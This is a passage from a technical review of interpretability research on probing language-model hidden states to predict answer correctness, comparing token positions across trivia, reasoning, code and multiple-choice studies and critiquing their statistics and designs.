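A probe can still predict correctness without the question, perhaps partly because many responses repeat the question. "Hartford" on its own is neither right nor wrong, but "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" is a complete claim, which a model can check against what it learned in training even when the prompt is gone. Luo and colleagues don't separate such responses from those that give only the name.

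For a bare name, the state can reflect only how plausible the text is as an answer, such as whether the name is familiar or the phrase complete. Plausibility could be a rough guide to correctness, since a model that lacks a fact may produce an odd or vague answer. This would also fit the link between answer-anchored cases and obscure subjects. But predictions that stay the same without the question aren't necessarily accurate, as the test measured how much predictions changed, not how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

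*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) examined 13,960 wrong answers from four models, and a language model with web search judged 81% of them to be the right kind of thing for the question. A detector that judged plausibility only by checking for the right kind of answer would catch at most a fifth of such errors, and it would need the question to make that check.

Models also respond to finer differences in plausibility. In the follow-up study, Gemma judged wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 questions. It accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. Gemma had access to the question throughout, so a model that compares question and answer can still accept a wrong answer that is plausible.

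The question-anchored signal may not indicate truth either. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject. For instance, a model's strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago can help it say correctly that he taught law there, but can also lead it to say wrongly that he was born there.

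They measured this link by blocking attention from the subject and recording how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the subject more than the average right answer did, and an unassociated error otherwise. In LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the final token's last layer separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.69. In Mistral-7B, the values were 0.92 and 0.63.

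Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of responses about the most popular subjects and 1% of responses about the least popular. Luo and colleagues found more question-anchored predictions for well-known subjects too, so a strong flow of information from the question may indicate a strong association rather than a true answer.

However, Cheang and colleagues seem to have read the model's state just before it answered, at the final layer. A probe in the middle layers at the completed answer might better separate associated errors from correct answers. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a test would help settle how much a correctness probe detects beyond the strength of an association.

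The answer-anchored signal likely reflects real knowledge when the response restates the question and mostly plausibility when it does not. An experiment could separate the two by pairing the same short answer with two questions, one it answers correctly and one it answers incorrectly. Without the question, the model's states would be identical in both cases, so any ability to tell them apart must come from comparing the question and answer.

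### Where question and answer first meet

Because attention is causal, the state at "ford" is the first that can depend on both the question and the whole name. The next token, the post-answer token, can receive the result without also having to represent the answer.

The interventions show that Gemma and Qwen use the states at these two tokens when they rate or check an answer. They may also explain why probes often work well at intermediate layers. In Gemma, which has 62 layers, the last answer token had its strongest effect on error detection by layer 15 to 22, and the newline had its strongest effect at about layers 25 to 30. After that, the end of the prompt had the most effect. A probe at the post-answer token might therefore be most accurate at a somewhat later layer than one at the answer.

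Probes could read information from later tokens, but that information had no effect on Gemma's ratings or verdicts. This may be why probes at the end of a response can still detect errors. But the answers in these experiments were only a few tokens long, and the request for a judgment followed immediately. To explain the loss of signal in longer responses, someone would have to let a model keep writing after "Hartford", block the later tokens from attending to the answer or the token after it, and measure how much worse a correctness probe performs at the final full stop.

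## Signals before the answer, and outputs with no short answer

Some studies find that correctness is easiest to detect before the model writes anything, which doesn't fit the finding that detection peaks at the answer. The map by Orgad and colleagues also has a peak just after the prompt, but it is lower than the one at the answer. Some outputs have no short answer to read. Almost any token of a computer program can make it wrong, and a long chain of reasoning may state several answers before the last one.

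### A peak before the first token

*Detection Without Correction* tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. Position 0 is the model's state after the prompt, and positions 1 to 4 are the states that follow as it writes. At each position, the study compressed the states to between 97 and 184 numbers, then trained and tested a logistic regression on them with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives AUROC, with p-values for the difference between positions 0 and 4.

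| Model | Position 0 | Position 4 | p-value | Best probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
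| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Three of the four models with more than a billion parameters scored higher at position 0 than at position 4. The study concludes that larger models are most detectable before any output, but the evidence is weak. It reports that the result for Pythia-1.4B remains significant after the Holm correction for testing several models, but with seven tests the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The result would remain significant only if the correction covered just the four larger models. The p-values are probably too small anyway, because the t-tests treat five splits with overlapping training data as independent. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 320 of the 500 questions correctly, which gives each of its AUROC values a standard error of about 0.025, nearly as large as its drop of 0.029.

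The best probe scores are a bigger problem because they appear to contradict the claimed peak at position 0. The study describes them as the best across positions 0 to 4, but in all seven models they are higher than the scores at positions 0 and 4. If that description is accurate, every model's best score was at position 1, 2 or 3. The scores may instead come from different layers or a different selection procedure, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

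The answer also doesn't fall at a fixed numbered position. If a model answers the Connecticut question with just "Hartford", the answer takes up positions 1 and 2, and position 4 is past it. If the model begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", position 4 is "Connecticut" and the answer comes later. The study didn't locate the answer tokens, so it can't show that position 0 is a better place to read correctness than those tokens.

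Output confidence, the product of the token probabilities adjusted for length, beat the best probe in five of the seven models. The largest gap in the results is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the abstract gives 0.157. Orgad and colleagues also found that token probabilities could match a probe on trivia questions in base models. The study argues that probes are still useful because only they can flag an error before the model writes anything. But the model also computes the probability of its first token at position 0, so a simple version of the confidence score would be available just as early.

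Finally, the study tried to correct wrong answers by steering the state at position 0 along the difference between right and wrong answers, at six strengths in each model. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any answers, and the study reports the same result when it sampled answers at random. The sampling result is suspicious because sampling alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones. In Orgad and colleagues' samples, a random answer was sometimes right even where the model usually gave the same wrong one. The steering may therefore have garbled the output. Even a working intervention might not help much, since a direction that separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't doesn't contain the missing facts.

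### The first output token

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained random forests to predict whether an answer would be correct from the hidden state at the first output token, using six chat models. At each model's best layer, AUROC ranged from 0.616 to 0.774 on TriviaQA and from 0.576 to 0.740 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The paper's main reported figure is about 75% accuracy, but always guessing the more common label would have been right 57% to 74% of the time on TriviaQA, depending on the model.

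Another of their detectors used every token position, though they did not probe hidden states at later tokens. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate states to get a next-token prediction from each layer. Its average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the hidden-state detector. Reading later tokens probably doesn't explain most of that gain, because the logit-lens detector was still about 0.1 ahead on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. The logit-lens detector also combined all the layers, while the hidden-state detector used one.

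The scores at the first token look low next to other results for the same model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, Liu, Jain and colleagues report 0.647 at the first token, while Orgad and colleagues report 0.83 at the answer and 0.81 at the last generated token. The reading position may explain part of this difference, and so may the use of a random forest, which often does poorly on thousands of weakly informative numbers. The comparison does not support the idea that the first token is the best place to read.

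AUROC at the first token rose with depth instead of peaking in the middle layers. This fits the prediction that late layers lose less of the signal just before an answer than after it.

### Early in the reasoning

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests early signals more carefully. It used Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model solved synthetic logic puzzles, reasoning in text before choosing "True", "False" or "Unknown". A probe read the average state over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. The study left out responses that had already stated an answer by then. The 48-token cutoff was chosen without using the correctness labels.

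The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's token probabilities over the same stretch reached 0.515. On the same puzzles, a probe that read everything up to the final-answer line scored 0.782, so waiting until then seems to add little. However, the two tests cover somewhat different responses, and both average over all the tokens, which could hide a strong signal at the point where the model reaches its conclusion.

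The answer also often appears before the final-answer line. In an earlier set of 510 puzzles, 56% of the responses with a readable answer had stated the right conclusion before that line. A probe placed just before the line may be checking an answer the model has already given, so the study added the earlier cut.

Much of the early signal reflects how hard the puzzle is. Prompt length and the number of proof steps alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686. In a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, token probabilities and simple features of the question reached 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the hidden states. Even so, the first 48 tokens added about 0.05 to the AUROC achieved with the question's features and the last prompt token.

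Difficulty also can't explain why the probe could tell right from wrong responses to the same puzzle. The table shows how that result changed with the number of tokens the probe read.

| Tokens read | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right response scored higher | 63% | 71% | 74% | 71% | 68% | 61% |

The apparent peak at 48 tokens may not be real. Each figure comes from a small number of pairs, and the pairs differ between cutoffs because responses drop out once they state an answer. A language model fine-tuned to read the text of the first 48 tokens did nearly as well as the probe (72%), so much of the signal was already in the wording. The result didn't clearly hold elsewhere. The probe scored the right response higher in 57% of pairs for a sibling model and in 53% for Ouro-RLTT on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and both figures are compatible with chance.

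Looped models run the same layer several times, so probes can also test one layer at different depths of the computation. In a separate test, a probe ranked finished candidate answers to the same question by quality. Picking at random would have found a best answer 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe's top choice was a best answer 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. Layer 8 in the third loop comes just past the middle of the whole computation, so accuracy seems to depend on how much processing has taken place rather than on which layer does it. Accuracy then stayed roughly level to the end. Probes on late layers in the fourth loop did no better than 63%, but there was no clear loss in the last layers.

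Studies of ordinary reasoning models differ on when the signal appears. In its review of this research, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a study in which Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) predicted, before a chain of thought started, whether it would succeed. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead found that right and wrong solutions look alike in their early steps and diverge in the late ones. Their result is closer to that of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that information about confidence built up in Magistral over the course of its reasoning.

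Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), also covered in that review, probed intermediate answers, which a model states before it continues reasoning. The probes could predict whether an intermediate answer was right, which makes it possible to stop the reasoning early. This extends reading at the answer to long reasoning, where a trace can contain several answers, each with its own exact answer tokens and label. A detector could check each answer as it appears.

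### Computer programs

A program has exact answer tokens in principle, but they can include nearly every token in the program, because swapping one operator or variable name can make every test fail.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* used a probe that reads the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model generates any code. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made a first attempt at each of 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and about 40% of the attempts passed. The probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still scored 0.842 after a correction for length.

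Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, however. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a probe that detected only difficulty would do well without any information about the particular program. The study also cut off each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need a long solution. The study tested only layers 29 to 36 of 36 and no token after the prompt, so it doesn't show whether probing the prompt works better or worse than probing the code.

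Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, made that comparison. Two models wrote up to ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, in Python, C++ and Java. A linear probe read either the last prompt token or the last token of the code. The table gives AUROC for all programs together and for pairs of programs for the same problem.

| Model | Token read | All programs | Same problem |
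|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Last prompt token | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Last code token | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Last prompt token | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Last code token | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen3-Coder, probes at the last prompt token and on the code look equally good when programs are pooled across problems, but only the probe on the code can distinguish right from wrong programs for the same problem. At the last prompt token, all programs for a problem share one state, so the true value for that comparison must be 0.5. The reported 0.514 and 0.524 presumably come from tiny numerical differences between runs, so a gap of 0.02 in this table means little.

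Pooled AUROC hides the difference because it is an average over two kinds of pairs:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}},$$

where $w$ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem. Qwen3-Coder's Python test set had 1,423 programs for 178 problems, which makes $w$ less than 1%. Raising $A_{\text{same}}$ from 0.51 to 0.62 therefore adds less than 0.001 to the pooled score. A position can be far better for choosing between programs without any visible gain in the usual measure.

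The pooled scores for gpt-oss do differ, by 0.14. Its attempts at a given problem may vary more in outcome, which would limit how well any probe at the prompt could score. The code token's advantage within a problem also shrank when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another, where it scored about 0.62 for both models.

The last code token isn't always the best place to read a program's correctness. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* compared the model's internal state at the last token with the average state over the response, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It scored each program by how far its state lay along the direction from the average state for wrong programs to the average for right ones. It then picked the highest-scoring of four candidates, a task where guessing would succeed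 25% of the time.

| Benchmark | Last token | Average over the response |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48% to 54% | 71% to 77% |
| HumanEval | 65% to 75% | 50% to 64% |

BigCodeBench consists of practical tasks that use software libraries, while HumanEval has short, self-contained problems. The study offers no firm explanation for the reversal. An average may suit programs that can go wrong in many places, but it may also pick up style. The study fitted its directions to pairs of a reference solution and a model's failed attempt, which can differ in many ways besides the bug.

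To isolate the bug, the study inserted single faults into the reference solutions and fitted new directions to those pairs. The new directions separated unseen pairs of this kind 83% of the time on BigCodeBench. They succeeded only 20% of the time on the original task of choosing among four candidates, averaged over reading positions and prompts, worse than guessing. Recognizing a damaged copy of a good program seems to be a different task from judging an independent attempt.

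The prompt matters too. On BigCodeBench, the last token gave 63% to 69% when the prompt asked about the code's correctness and ended with "The amount of correctness in the code is". This fits the idea that a state mainly holds what the model needs for its next token, because the next token here depends on correctness. On HumanEval, though, plain prompts worked better.

### Choosing an option before its letter

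A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so its answer token is easy to find. But the model may choose an option well before it writes the letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt studied this in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 four-option school science questions. Each prompt listed the options on separate lines and ended with "Answer: (", and the model then wrote a letter.

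A probe on the middle layers could identify the winning option at the newline after the last option. At the tokens of "Answer: (", a probe could do so only in the late layers. Wong and colleagues tested whether the probes had learned the option or its letter by reassigning the letters without moving the options or retraining the probes. In a question about Connecticut, "(A) Hartford" might become "(C) Hartford" while staying first in the list. At the newline, the probes could still identify the winning option's place in the list but not its new letter. The reverse was true close to the answer. The model seems to pick an option first and attach the letter later.

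They then tested whether these signals affect the output. They ran an altered prompt, copied in the part of the state that the probe reads from the original run, and measured how much of the original answer's logit came back:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. The value was close to 0 at the newline after the options and above 1 at the final "(". The early signal was easy to read, but copying it didn't change the letter.

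Another result fits the two-stage account less well. A probe at the newline after each option could estimate whether that option was correct. Copying the probe's signal between options with the same letter recovered 38% to 87% of the effect, while copying it between options with the same content recovered almost nothing. So some of the information that affects the output is tied to the letter earlier than the account suggests.

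These probes identify which option the model will choose, not whether that choice is right, so they don't measure error detection at either position. They do show that the end of a multiple-choice prompt isn't really "before the answer", since the prompt already contains every possible answer. On IMDB, where the model picks one of two labels, Orgad and colleagues found that probing at the end of the question worked almost as well as probing at the answer. An early choice might explain this, but probing at the answer was clearly better on Winobias, which also has two possible answers.

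### Why the early results differ

Question difficulty is the best-supported explanation for strong readings at the prompt. It affects whether the answer will be right, and a probe can often detect it before the model writes anything. When difficulty varies a lot, as in programming benchmarks, it can largely determine the pooled score at every position. Liu, Tang and Tung's question-only detector, which scored 0.831, probably benefited from such differences. But difficulty can't explain why the probe at the answer scored higher in 39 of 40 comparisons by Orgad and colleagues, because their questions were equally hard at both positions.

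The evidence that post-training causes the peak at position 0 is much weaker. *Detection Without Correction* links the peak to "structured post-training" because Qwen2.5-7B shows the drop and Pythia-6.9B, a base model, doesn't. The study acknowledges that these models also differ in architecture and training data. The larger drops in its results come from two other base models, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Post-training does change what a model writes in its first tokens. In the looped study, for example, the sibling model often filled its first 32 tokens with extra answer options it had invented, so a probe there had little reasoning to read.

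Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in response length and in how positions are named. Studies that seem to probe "early" give their probes very different amounts of text.

| Study | Position | What the state can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| *Detection Without Correction* | Position 0 | The question |
| Liu, Jain and colleagues | First output token | The question and at most one token of the response |
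| *Operational Proto-Introspection* | First 48 tokens, averaged with the prompt | The question and the start of the reasoning |
| Wong and colleagues | Newline after the options | The question and all possible answers |

When a model answers in one or two words, the first output token may already be part of the answer. In a long response, the first token is a word like "The". A result about "the first token" can therefore be evidence that the correctness signal peaks at the answer in one study, and evidence against that in another.

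### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison of token positions would use one set of responses from one model and probe each at the last prompt token, the first and last exact answer tokens, the post-answer token and the last generated token. Every position would get the same training questions and the same kind of probe, with the layer chosen separately for each position on validation data. Repeating the test on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would isolate the effect of post-training, and repeating it with short and long responses to the same questions would isolate the effect of length.

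The model should also answer each question several times, so that researchers can report AUROC for separating right from wrong responses to the same question, alongside the pooled value. A probe at the prompt position should score exactly 0.5 within a question, which provides a check on the method. Baselines given only the question or only the text would show how much of the signal requires hidden states.

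For reasoning, researchers should label each stated answer by its own correctness, not the final answer's. For code, they could take programs with a single known fault and read the model's states just before the fault, at the fault and at the end of the program. The faults should come from the model's own failed attempts, because directions fitted to artificial faults transferred poorly.

The test also needs enough questions. At an AUROC near 0.63, 500 questions give a standard error of about 0.025, and reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 3,200.
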